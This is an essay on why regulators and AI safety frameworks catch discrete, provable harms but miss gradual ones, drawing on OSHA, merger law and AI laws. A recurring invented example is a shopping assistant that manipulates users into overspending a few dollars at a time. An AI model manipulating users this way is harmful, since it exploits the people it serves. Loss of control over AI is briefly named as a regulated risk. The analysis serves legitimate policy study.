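# Why oversight institutions focus on legible harms and miss diffuse ones

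## What makes a harm easy or hard for an overseer to see

An oversight institution is any body whose job is to check the conduct of others, such as a regulator, an election observer mission, a content moderation team, an auditor or a team that evaluates AI models. Critics of these bodies have made much the same complaint, that they pursue separate, provable violations and miss damage that builds up in small steps, each of which looks acceptable by itself. Judith Kelley, a political scientist who studies election observers, calls this tendency in observers subtlety bias. Some writers on AI make a related point about accumulative risk, which develops through repeated use without any one clearly harmful output. The complaint is hard to test because an overseer may have good reasons for leaving a slow harm alone.

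Election observers can document ballot stuffing more easily than biased news coverage. When a party official pushes three hundred false ballots into a box at one polling station, an observer can record the place, the time and the official's name, and cite the article of the electoral law that forbids it. By contrast, a country's main broadcaster might give the governing party slightly warmer coverage every evening for six years without any single bulletin breaking a rule. An observer who arrives two weeks before polling day would have no specific event to record. Many viewers would never notice the slant, and people who voted for the government would have had other reasons as well, so it would be hard to tell whether the coverage shifted more votes than the false ballots added, fewer, or none.

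The false ballots are a legible harm, which means an outsider can tie the harm to one event, one actor and one rule, and so can record and prove it. The slanted coverage, if it did damage, is a diffuse harm, which is spread over many people, occasions or causes. Each part of a diffuse harm is small or permitted, and the harm is visible only when the parts are added together.

A harm can be spread over people, time or causes, and each kind of spread requires different evidence. If a company overcharges a million customers by two dollars each, hardly anyone has a reason to complain, and somebody has to add up the losses. Yet the overcharge has one source and breaks one rule, so a single audit of the billing software can expose it. Hearing loss in a noisy workshop is spread over time. No single shift does noticeable damage, so an examiner needs a baseline, the level from which to measure a change.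 When a man who smoked and worked with dust develops lung disease, the harm is spread over causes. Even a perfect medical record can't show how much each contributed, so researchers must compare groups with different exposures. Six years of slanted coverage is a hard case because the harm is spread in all three ways.

The word "legible" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it in work such as *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). Surnames, numbered roads and standard measures make a place legible to a state because they let an official from outside identify the people and things in it, and so count, tax and manage them. Scott argued that officials gain this clarity through a kind of tunnel vision, and that using it changes what they observe. After the French state began to tax doors and windows, for example, peasants built houses with fewer of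 them.

Both legible and diffuse harms can be large or small. Murders and refinery explosions are legible and serious. A slightly confusing tax form does diffuse harm to millions of people, but is probably too minor for anyone to spend a career on. Deaths from work in the United States include large harms of both kinds. According to *Releases 35th annual “Death on the Job” report* (2026), a summary from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, traumatic injuries at work killed 5,070 people in 2024 and occupational diseases killed an estimated 135,000. The injuries are legible, while the disease figure, about 27 times as large, has to be an estimate because a cancer can seldom be traced to a particular date at work and usually has other possible causes.

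### Why overseers lean towards the legible

One explanation starts from the effort it takes to look for harm. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) disputed the view that the US Congress neglected its duty to oversee federal agencies, and distinguished police-patrol from fire-alarm oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer examines a sample of conduct on its own initiative. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides on the theory, *The Bureaucracy*, list the typical activities as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field, and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer waits for outside complaints or incidents and then responds. It works mainly to make complaints possible, for instance by giving citizens access to information and the standing to challenge an agency in court.

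McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that legislators want to be re-elected, and so want credit for solving problems and no blame for causing them. A legislator on patrol spends many hours on agency decisions that no voter minds, whereas an alarm brings only decisions that someone has complained about. The complainant has already found the problem, and the legislator who steps in gets the credit. On this argument, legislators are rational to prefer alarms, and Congress can hold agencies to account while appearing to do very little. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021), a review of the theory, points out that the prospect of an alarm may even keep officials in line beforehand.

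All of this requires a person who notices the harm, knows whom to blame and cares enough to act, and a diffuse harm may have no such person. Cameron and Gordon also collect some less obvious difficulties. The economist Canice Prendergast showed that an agency's clients complain when it wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one, so a superior who relies on complaints hears only about the wrongful refusals. Work on American appeal courts found that a higher court may come to ignore a judge who dissents too readily. In Cameron and Gordon's own model of elections, an alarm from a challenger informs voters only if they can verify it with almost no effort, because otherwise the incumbent can call it a fake. Being that easy to verify is close to what makes a harm legible, so the alarm system filters out diffuse harms twice, first when people decide whether to complain and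 again when others decide whether to believe them.

McCubbins later made the case for delegation more conditional. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) derives conditions under which legislators get better government by delegating to expert officials, and others under which delegation amounts to abdication. The theory is also about politicians. A factory inspectorate or an observer mission has no voters to thank it, so the argument about saving resources applies to such bodies better than the argument about winning credit.

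Even when an overseer has the money to patrol, its staff must decide how to spend the day, and how their employer judges them affects that choice. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, opened with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that appear on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model in which the opponents can be right.

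In its simplest form the model has an employee who divides attention between two tasks, giving t₁ to one and t₂ to the other, at a personal cost C that depends only on the total. The employer pays a fixed sum β plus a rate α for measured results on each task. Leaving aside errors of measurement, the employee's gain is

β + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

An hour of work is equally burdensome to the employee on either task, so if α₁ is larger than α₂, the employee spends every hour on the task that pays α₁. If nobody can measure the other task, α₂ has to be zero, and any positive reward for measured work, whatever its size, draws all attention away from unmeasured work. The full model adds the cost of noisy measurement. An employee who dislikes risk needs compensation for swings in pay, equal to ½rαᵀΣα, where r measures the employee's dislike of risk and Σ describes the size and correlation of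 the measurement errors. An employer can therefore reward a badly measured task, but doing so is expensive.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well and staff respond strongly to incentives. This assumes that staff will do a reasonable day's work without a bonus, which is perhaps a safer assumption about inspectors than about salesmen. A second remedy in the model is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For a regulator, that would mean a separate unit for slow harms that is not subject to casework targets.

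The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, has run into this problem repeatedly. A 1979 article in the AEI Journal on Government and Society complained that its inspectors had strong motives to cite long lists of violations as proof that they were doing a good job. Kapust (2019), then acting head of OSHA's enforcement programmes, conceded in the memorandum *Revisions to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Weighting System* that counting completed inspections had "created an unintended incentive to complete less demanding inspections". OSHA had begun to correct for this in October 2015 by giving some inspections extra credit. "All inspections aren't equal", its then chief, David Michaels, said at the time, according to the National Law Review's *Complex OSHA Inspections to Get More Attention Under New Enforcement Weighting*.

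The share of inspections earning extra credit fell from 13.8% in the scheme's first fiscal year to 12.1% in the second and 11.8% in the third, according to figures OSHA (2019) released with the memorandum. There is no figure from before the change to compare with, and a new administration took office partway through, so the decline does not refute the multitask argument. The scheme's design is also a reason to expect little change. OSHA set the basic credit for each type of inspection by averaging the ratio of its working hours to a norm of 27.8 and the ratio of its elapsed days to a norm of 36. A type that took three times as long on both measures earned three times the credit, so it earned the same credit per hour as routine work. This removed a penalty on hard cases but did not make them more attractive than routine ones. OSHA noted that the formula left out the value or impact of an inspection.

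OSHA's revised weights, in force from fiscal year 2020, did take impact into account. Planned inspections for falls, electrocution and being struck or caught by objects had a basic credit of 0.5, which OSHA multiplied by six. The group containing heat, ergonomics (which covers strain injuries), noise and air contaminants had a basic credit of 1.5, which OSHA multiplied by 1.33. For the same measured effort, an inspector therefore earns about four and a half times as much credit on falls as on air sampling. The group with the lower multiplier also includes amputations and workplace violence, so the grouping doesn't cleanly separate legible harms from diffuse ones. OSHA's reason was that the favoured hazards are the leading causes of death in construction, apart from highway collisions. That choice may well be right, but the deaths it is based on are those that happen immediately.

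A scorecard can reward only what somebody can observe. In *Bureaucracy* (2000, first published in 1989), James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe outputs, meaning the work that staff do from day to day, and outcomes, meaning what changes in the world because of that work.

| Type of agency | Can managers observe the work? | Can managers observe the results? | Example |
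|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | Police patrol, school teaching |

Wilson applied the labels to agencies, but different labels can fit a single inspectorate depending on the harm. When an inspector orders a guard for a circular saw, the manager can check the visit and the guard, and can later count finger injuries. When an inspector looks into solvent fumes, the manager can check the visit, but any cancers would appear twenty years later. In Wilson's terms, the office does production work on saws and procedural work on solvents, where the manager will tend to focus on visits because the results can't yet be seen.

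In a later essay on the police, *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, Wilson (1993) warned that response times, arrest rates and clearance rates (the share of recorded crimes that the police count as solved) may bear no relation to crime or public order. He thought the search for better city-wide statistics was doomed. He proposed instead choosing a neighbourhood, defining its problem, and comparing conditions before and after the police act. A department could pay a resident to count suspected drug dealers and sleeping vagrants at fixed hours, or telephone a random sample of households. Wilson expected some of these local results to contradict the city-wide crime rate. How observable a harm is therefore depends partly on what an overseer is prepared to measure, and at what scale.

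The three explanations are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. If searching costs too much, a budget for patrols should help. If the scorecard is the problem, the overseer can change it or stop using it. If nobody can observe the result of the work, neither money nor a new scorecard will help much until somebody finds a way to measure that result.

### An inspector with 100 hours

None of this shows that favoring legible harms is a mistake. Suppose an inspector has 100 hours. A discrete case, one about a single legible harm, takes 5 hours and succeeds 80% of the time. An inquiry into a diffuse harm takes 50 hours and succeeds 20% of the time. In the last two rows of the table, one unit is the harm in one discrete case, and a successful finding is assumed to prevent the harm.

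| | All hours on discrete cases | All hours on diffuse inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Cases attempted | 20 | 2 |
| Expected findings | 16 | 0.4 |
| Harm prevented, if each diffuse harm is 100 times as large | 16 | 40 |
| Harm prevented, if each diffuse harm is 30 times as large | 16 | 12 |

If a diffuse harm is 100 times the size of a discrete one, the diffuse inquiries prevent more harm on average, 40 units against 16. If it is 30 times the size, the discrete cases prevent more, 16 units against 12. The two are equal at 40 times, where 0.4 diffuse findings are worth 16 units. A count of findings is always 16 for the discrete cases and 0.4 for the diffuse inquiries, because it leaves out the size of the harm. An inspector who spends the 100 hours on two diffuse inquiries, each with a four in five chance of failure, has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of ending with nothing to report.

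The numbers are invented and the assumptions are generous. An inspector who takes the gravest discrete cases first will gain less from the twentieth than from the first, which is a reason to mix the two kinds of work. The calculation also leaves out deterrence. The break-even point is sensitive to the inputs. It doubles to 80 if diffuse inquiries succeed only 10% of the time, and falls to 20 if a better method cuts each inquiry to 25 hours.

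Suppose an outsider finds sixteen discrete violations and no diffuse inquiry in this inspector's file. The inspector may have a blind spot, ignoring a diffuse harm 100 times as large as a discrete one because no one complains or because the office counts findings. But the file would look the same if the diffuse harm were 30 times as large and the inspector had sensibly spent the hours where they prevent the most harm, or if it were perhaps twice as large and seemed big only because it touched so many people. The difference between these last two cases matters in practice. Halving the time an inquiry takes would make the harm of size 30 worth pursuing, with 24 units of harm prevented against 16, but would still leave the harm of size 2 far behind.

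To tell whether an overseer is setting priorities or has a blind spot, one needs an estimate of the harm's size from outside the overseer's own casework, which contains mostly what it went looking for. A random sample, a survey or a disease registry can provide this. One also needs to know what resources an inquiry into a diffuse harm takes and how often such inquiries succeed. An overseer that has never attempted one cannot know this, and the best way to learn is a trial in which some offices, chosen at random, spend a fixed share of their hours on such inquiries. An overseer that is setting priorities should also move hours towards a diffuse harm when a cheaper test arrives or a new study doubles the estimate of the damage. If it doesn't, and no one in the organisation can produce the comparison that supposedly justified the old allocation, a blind spot is the more likely explanation.

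An estimated 135,000 deaths from work-related disease make it very hard to call that harm small. Comparing the ratio of 27 with the break-even point of 40 would be wrong, though, because the ratio is based on national totals, and the inspector's choice depends on how many deaths an hour of work prevents. Much of today's disease comes from exposures decades ago, some of which have since ended. Whether OSHA's weights reflect a blind spot or a defensible priority depends on how many deaths an hour of air sampling prevents compared with an hour inspecting scaffolding. Neither the death totals nor the inspection counts measure that.

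Case histories are the usual evidence that overseers neglect slow harms, but they are a skewed sample because people write them after a harm has proved serious. Suppose a regulator faces 100 suspected slow harms, of which five are real, and a 50-hour inquiry uncovers a real one 20% of the time. Investigating all 100 would take 5,000 hours and expose one harm on average. The same hours spent on discrete cases would produce 800 findings. Unless exposing the one harm is worth more than exposing 800 ordinary violations, the regulator does better to investigate none of the suspected harms. A historian who later studies the five real harms will find that the regulator ignored all of them, which will look like neglect. No one will write a history of the 95 unfounded suspicions, or of the violations that would have gone unpunished while the regulator pursued them.

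A researcher can still learn things from a well-documented history that arithmetic can't show, such as whether anyone inside the institution saw the warning signs and what reason they gave at the time for doing nothing. Having no rule against a practice is a different reason from having looked and found the effect too small. But to learn how often overseers get this wrong, a researcher would have to list the suspected harms before knowing how any of them turned out, then follow all of them, including the uninteresting ones.

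## How definitions and thresholds leave gradual harm out of the remit

An inspector with 100 hours can choose to spend them on a diffuse harm, but many overseers can't, because a legislature or a company has defined which harms count and left out the slow ones. Cases about those harms never reach the overseers, so nobody weighs them against other work.

### Mergers too small to report

American merger control offers unusually good evidence of how reporting thresholds affect oversight, because Congress once changed a threshold abruptly and left the underlying law alone. Before 1976, rivals could merge quietly and combine their businesses before the government objected, which made the merger very hard to undo. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, gives the example of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential competitor.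 The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore required companies to notify the government before a large merger and then wait, typically for up to 30 days. Smaller deals were exempt from notification. A small merger that damages competition is still illegal, but officials have to find out about it some other way.

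In 2001 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million. (The old rule combined a test of $10 million in assets with one of $15 million in deal value, so accounts of the change give either number as the starting point.) The economist Thomas Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change as a natural experiment. He split deals into those that the new threshold exempted and those large enough to need notification throughout. A simple before-and-after count would have confused the new rule with the business cycle, which pushes all mergers up and down. So he also separated mergers between competitors from other mergers, and in effect calculated

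effect = (C_small − O_small) − (C_large − O_large).

C is the change after 2001 in mergers between competitors, and O is the change in other mergers. "Small" mergers are newly exempt and "large" ones are still reportable. If small companies of every kind had become keener to sell, C_small and O_small would have risen together and cancelled out. If competitors of every size had become keener to merge, the second bracket would have removed that effect.

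The data covered more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. Notifications fell by 70% after the change, and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Among those deals, mergers between competitors rose by about 324 a year relative to the comparison groups. Wollmann concluded that nearly all of the rise came from companies responding to weaker scrutiny. The old threshold had therefore deterred mergers that companies expected to be challenged, an effect that case counts could not show because those mergers were never proposed.

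Each of these deals was small. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the acquired company's average revenue at $15.42 million. Multiplying that by 324 mergers and ten years gives about $50 billion of business (the appendix gives $53.0 billion, or $60.6 billion by a second method). For all 39,541 exempt mergers between competitors over the 18 years, including those too small to report even under the old rule, the total is $407 billion, roughly 2% of a year's revenue in the American industries he studied.

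But revenue can change hands without causing harm, which was Stapp's main criticism. He accepted that the higher threshold led to more mergers. But some mergers make companies more efficient, and Wollmann's industry categories are far broader than the markets in which companies compete, so two companies counted as competitors may never have sought the same customers. The government also blocked an average of only 13 mergers a year before the change and nine after it, which makes any effect on blocking hard to detect. Wollmann had written that the findings did not favour one policy over another without a comparison of costs and benefits. On the evidence available in 2019, Stapp was right that nobody had shown the extra mergers to be harmful.

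There is now better evidence from the dialysis industry. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* follows about 4,000 changes of ownership at American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report about half of them, and the rest were exempt. Patients need several treatments a week and go to a clinic nearby, so a local market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each, and a single purchase can create a monopoly. Because the government sets most of the prices, clinics compete mainly on quality. When a reportable purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that review mergers, made the companies give up clinics in close to 90% of cases. It almost never did so for exempt purchases with the same effect.

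After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimated that notification of every dialysis merger would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million. The estimate comes from a model that leaves out the companies' own paperwork and assumes the FTC would have treated small deals as it treated large ones. Still, the estimated benefits are about 200 times the government's cost, which leaves room for a good deal of error. Dialysis may be an extreme case, and the result may not hold for software or funeral homes.

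Companies have also adapted to the threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* found more deals than expected just below it. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* found that buyers kept the price of a deal secret more often after 2001, apparently because publicity could alert officials to a merger that nobody had to report. His 2019 study had left out deals with secret prices, about 60% of the total, and he now thinks existing estimates missed more than half of the consolidation.

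### Adding up a series of purchases

Each dialysis purchase was fairly legible, with one buyer, one date and one statute. Officials missed it because Congress had used the size of a deal as a proxy for its effect on competition, which doesn't work in small markets. A lower threshold would solve that problem, but it would not address a company that becomes dominant through many purchases, each harmless enough by itself.

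Suppose ten firms each have 10% of a market. Economists measure concentration with an index that adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, which here comes to 1,000. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If one firm buys a rival, the index rises by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. If it then buys another, the index rises by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. In the dialysis study, Wollmann classed a rise of more than about 500 as large. Neither purchase reaches that level, but together they add 600 and leave one firm with 30% of the market. The purchases count as a large rise only if officials measure from a baseline fixed before the first one, rather than resetting it after each.

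The FTC and the U.S. Department of Justice tried to fix the baseline by announcing in their December 2023 merger guidelines that they might examine a series of acquisitions as a whole. Under *Guideline 8*, officials can use a buyer's past deals and its plans for future ones as evidence of a strategy. The guideline quotes a 1949 House of Representatives report on the need for "intervention in a cumulative process". The 2023 guidelines still shape merger review, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a guide for lawyers.

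The FTC applied this idea in 2023 when it sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners. The private equity firm Welsh Carson created the company in 2012, and the company then acquired at least 15 anaesthesia practices in Texas, according to Troutman Pepper's *PE Firm Escapes FTC’s Challenge to Texas Anesthesiology Roll-Up* (2024). The FTC alleged that the acquisitions cost Texans tens of millions of dollars a year in higher prices. A judge dismissed Welsh Carson from the case but allowed the challenge to the series of acquisitions to proceed. In April 2026 the FTC announced a preliminary settlement on confidential terms, and the following month the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Federal Trade Commission v. U.S. Anesthesia Partners Inc. et al* (2026), paused proceedings until 18 November. If the case settles, there will be no trial on whether the series was unlawful.

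A company can fairly object to this kind of rule on two grounds. When it buys its third practice, it needs to know whether the purchase is legal, and the answer shouldn't depend on a fifteenth purchase it hasn't yet planned. The rule might also treat companies unequally, because two could buy identical practices on the same day and only the one with a history of buying would face a challenge. The second objection seems weaker to the extent that the history changes the purchase's effect, as in the example above, where the second purchase adds twice as much concentration as the first. The first objection is stronger, and it supports telling companies in advance when a series of purchases will attract attention, perhaps through a published total.

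Wider reporting also costs money. In February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck down a longer merger notification form, partly because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not shown that its benefits "reasonably outweigh its significant and widespread costs", according to the legal news service Mondaq. The agencies went back to the previous form, which the FTC (2026) considers inadequate for modern mergers. In March they asked for public comment on a new rule. One question, according to the law firm Davis Polk, was whether notification should take account of a presidential order to review large investors' purchases of single-family homes, "including series of acquisitions". An investor could buy several thousand houses in one city without any single purchase coming near a threshold set for companies.

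The US Clean Water Act excludes some gradual harm because of the physical form of its source. A factory that discharges waste into a river through a pipe needs a permit that limits the discharge. The permit system covers "point sources", meaning pipes, ditches and other distinct channels, but the definition excludes agricultural stormwater and water that drains back from irrigated fields. A thousand farms can each lose a little fertiliser in the rain and together feed enough algae to deplete a bay's oxygen, without any of them needing a permit for it. There were practical reasons for this distinction, since an inspector can sample a pipe, while runoff changes with the weather and mixes with runoff from neighbouring land. The Act also requires states to calculate how much of a pollutant an overloaded river can take, including the farms' share, but the federal government can't enforce that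 share against farmers, so reductions depend largely on state programmes and subsidies.

### OpenAI's five criteria

AI companies partly define their own remit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a new model needs special safeguards. Each "Tracked Category" of risk has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A risk must meet five criteria to be added.

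The table applies the criteria to an invented case. A shopping assistant persuades each user to spend $1,200 a year more than they otherwise would, a few dollars at a time. With a million users the total is $1.2 billion a year, and with 500 million users it is $600 billion.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | The shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm | Passes |
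| Measurable | Tests of capability that closely track the potential for harm | Doubtful, because each effect is tiny and may need months of use to appear |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Fails with a million users; may pass with 500 million, if overspending counts as damage |
| Net new | Not possible with the tools of 2021 at the same scale, by the same actor or for the same cost | Arguable, since advertisers already did something similar |
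| Instantaneous or irremediable | Severe harm felt immediately, or no feasible way to remedy it | Probably fails, because the company could change the product and pay refunds |

The severity test doesn't require the damage to come from one event, so many small harms could meet it together. The fifth criterion is the main obstacle, but a slow harm can still meet it if nobody can undo the harm. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for tracking AI self-improvement, which it thought could bring a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration" with potentially irremediable results. One version of the Critical threshold for self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months, which shows that OpenAI can write a threshold for something that builds up over time.

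The fifth criterion has a sensible purpose. A company can wait for evidence if it can correct a harm after release, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. Congress introduced merger notification for the same reason, because completed mergers were so hard to undo. But a remedy is feasible only if somebody notices the harm in time. Refunds for the overspending are possible in principle, but nobody will pay them unless someone compares users' spending with a baseline. Some gradual influence can also become irreversible. For example, a slight shift in voters' opinions over three years might be reversible only until election day.

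The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI explained that the framework deals with a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists the measures that would cover persuasion instead: the company's rules on model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

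Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected within a day. In his commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society but thought OpenAI still had to do its share. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described an alarming ability to create content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. He also put OpenAI's argument to o3, one of the company's own models. Its response described the argument as coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research topic.

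The recommendation identifies the weakest point in OpenAI's explanation: it doesn't explain why persuasion is missing from the 2025 framework's second list, the "Research Categories". That list is for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria, and OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to it. Failing the criteria explains only why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Restoring the old Critical threshold, as the critics prefer, would bring back a check on content that can convince almost anyone, but it would miss a model that shifted the views of each of 100 million people very slightly.

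Moving a risk to another team can be a good division of labour, since in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, hard-to-measure work is best given to separate staff. But persuasion lost its threshold in the move. Under the framework, a High rating holds up a release until safeguards are in place, whereas the announcement sets no level of persuasive ability that would do so.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI tightened security and paused the work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. The announcement concerns security controls and repeats the 2025 definition of Critical cyber capability. It adds no criteria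 for choosing which risks to track and does not mention persuasion.

### The same harm under four AI laws and codes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

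The shopping assistant causes losses above the dollar threshold with only a million users, but it almost certainly falls outside the definition. The losses are spread across millions of conversations. A lawyer might argue that one faulty software update makes them a single incident, but ordinary persuasion is still not on the list of conduct. If the assistant lied to get the money, that could be theft by false pretences, and the case would then depend on the meaning of "single incident".

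Without those two words, the definition would eventually classify every very popular product as a catastrophe, because harm would add up with no time limit. If a billion people use a product for years, it will probably contribute in some way to 50 deaths, which is one user in 20 million. Large companies would reach the threshold before small ones with more dangerous products. The two words also give developers fair notice, since they can recognise an explosion or a cyberattack and know that it counts. A better rule for gradual harm would compare deaths or losses with a baseline and look for an excess.

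The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property", but it did not require that the harm come from a single incident. It covered only harm from weapons or from conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it. A long-running automated fraud might therefore have qualified, but the honest but pushy shopping assistant would not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that it be amended to follow California's law closely, so gradual harm is now about as likely to be covered in New York as in California.

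The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more promising. Developers can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess for the most capable models. The description covers the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs in large populations, and mentions "multi-turn interactions" and people who can't reasonably detect the influence. It doesn't require a single event or a minimum loss per person, so many small effects could qualify together if the distortion is strategic and the total is serious enough. It is harder to apply to assistants that flatter users because users like it, without anyone planning the effect.

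OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both the Californian and European requirements, lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Manipulation had been dropped from the company's Preparedness Framework, so this returns it to OpenAI's written commitments. The other three risks each have three tiers of capability with examples, but manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and does not yet estimate the severity and probability of the harm as it does for the others. It prefers to monitor use after release because it considers pre-release tests of a model a poor way to catch influence operations.

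That is a fair point about influence operations, where the danger depends on who is using the model and for what. It applies less well to a model that influences its ordinary users, because the developer could test long conversations before release. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, all of which have an organiser. The European description is broader. OpenAI's document also repeats the phrase "single incident", with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. It omits the serious injuries that count under the Californian statute, but it gives the figures as one example of severe harm, which leaves room for others.

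The EU AI Act itself goes further and bans some manipulation outright. Since February 2025, it has prohibited marketing or using AI systems in the EU that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to a person or group. It does not require intent to distort behaviour if the technique has that effect. A passage in the Act's preamble on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities also includes harms that "may be accumulated over time".

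So the shopping assistant's harm could count, either as $1,200 for each person or as $1.2 billion for the group. But the ban requires that judgement be "appreciably" impaired. A four-dollar nudge may hardly impair anyone's judgement, and the Act has no clear provision for adding up 300 slight impairments. A regulator would do better to argue that the assistant's whole strategy is the technique, and that the relevant decision is the user's spending over the year. It is uncertain whether courts would accept that. The ban is narrow for a good reason, since ordinary advertising and a friend's advice also change what people buy, and a company needs to know in advance which methods are illegal.

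### Checks for someone drafting a definition

The easiest check is to test each clause against an invented slow harm before adopting it, as the shopping assistant example does above. The harm should be clearly serious in total but clearly minor in each part. If the clause excludes this harm, the drafter can find the wording responsible and decide whether the exclusion was intended. In California, that wording is "single incident" and the list of conduct. In OpenAI's framework, it is mostly "instantaneous or irremediable".

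The most direct fix is to apply the threshold to the total of related acts over a period. Suppose companies must report only purchases above $50 million, and one company buys ten competitors in five years for $20 million each. It reports none of them. If the rule adds together all purchases in the same line of business over five years, the third brings the total to $60 million and the company must report. Drafters have to define "related" carefully. Purchases by one owner in one local market are an easy case. For AI, related harms might be similar losses among users of the same model, linked by the same feature. Without such a link, the total would include unrelated accidents.

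The period needs a fixed baseline, so that each small step doesn't become the starting point for judging the next. For harms to a large population, the total should also count only the harm beyond what would have happened anyway, as the 50 deaths illustrate. What a threshold measures matters as much as the level at which it is set. A threshold based on local market share would have caught the dialysis purchases that one based on price let through.

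Drafters can answer much of the objection about fair notice by separating the duty to report from the penalty. The law could require only a short form from anyone who reaches a cumulative total, and prohibit only conduct that officials have warned about or that meets a stricter test. Wollmann suggests simpler disclosure for small mergers, which would keep most of the information at a fraction of the cost. AI developers could file a similar summary of complaints and measured effects every six months, though incident reports have problems too.

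A drafter sometimes has good reason to leave out a slow harm. The rule should then name the body responsible for that harm and the evidence that would bring it back in. OpenAI identified where responsibility would lie when it moved persuasion from its framework to other policies. It could also have promised to restore persuasion to the framework if a trial found that several weeks of ordinary use shifted people's political opinions by more than a stated amount.

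## Finding harm through complaints, inspections and statistical surveillance

A drug regulator's remit needs no special wording to cover diffuse harm. If a medicine makes heart attacks slightly more common, that is a side effect, and it falls within the remit whether it affects ten patients or ten thousand. But someone has to discover it. The regulator can wait for doctors and patients to complain, which is fire-alarm oversight, or it can look for harm itself, by inspecting or by comparing large numbers of medical records.

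### Why nobody complains about a common illness

Suppose a drug raises its users' yearly risk of a heart attack from 1.0% to 1.5%, and a million people take it. It causes 5,000 extra heart attacks a year. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect 0.2 heart attacks a year among them without the drug and 0.3 with it. The doctor sees none in about three years out of four, and when one does happen, the patient was probably old or ill enough to have had it anyway, so the doctor has nothing to report. The table compares this drug with a second hypothetical drug, which causes a rare kind of liver failure.

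| | Heart-attack drug | Liver-failure drug |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without the drug | 1.0% | 1 in a million |
| Yearly risk with the drug | 1.5% | 100 in a million |
| Extra cases among a million users | 5,000 | 99 |
| Share of users' cases that the drug caused | 1 in 3 | 99 in 100 |

The liver drug causes about 100 cases of liver failure and the heart drug causes 5,000 heart attacks, but complaints will probably expose the liver drug first. About 100 doctors would each see a patient's liver fail for no obvious reason, and most would suspect the new drug. The 5,000 heart attacks are among 15,000 that users of the heart drug have, and nobody can tell which ones the drug caused.

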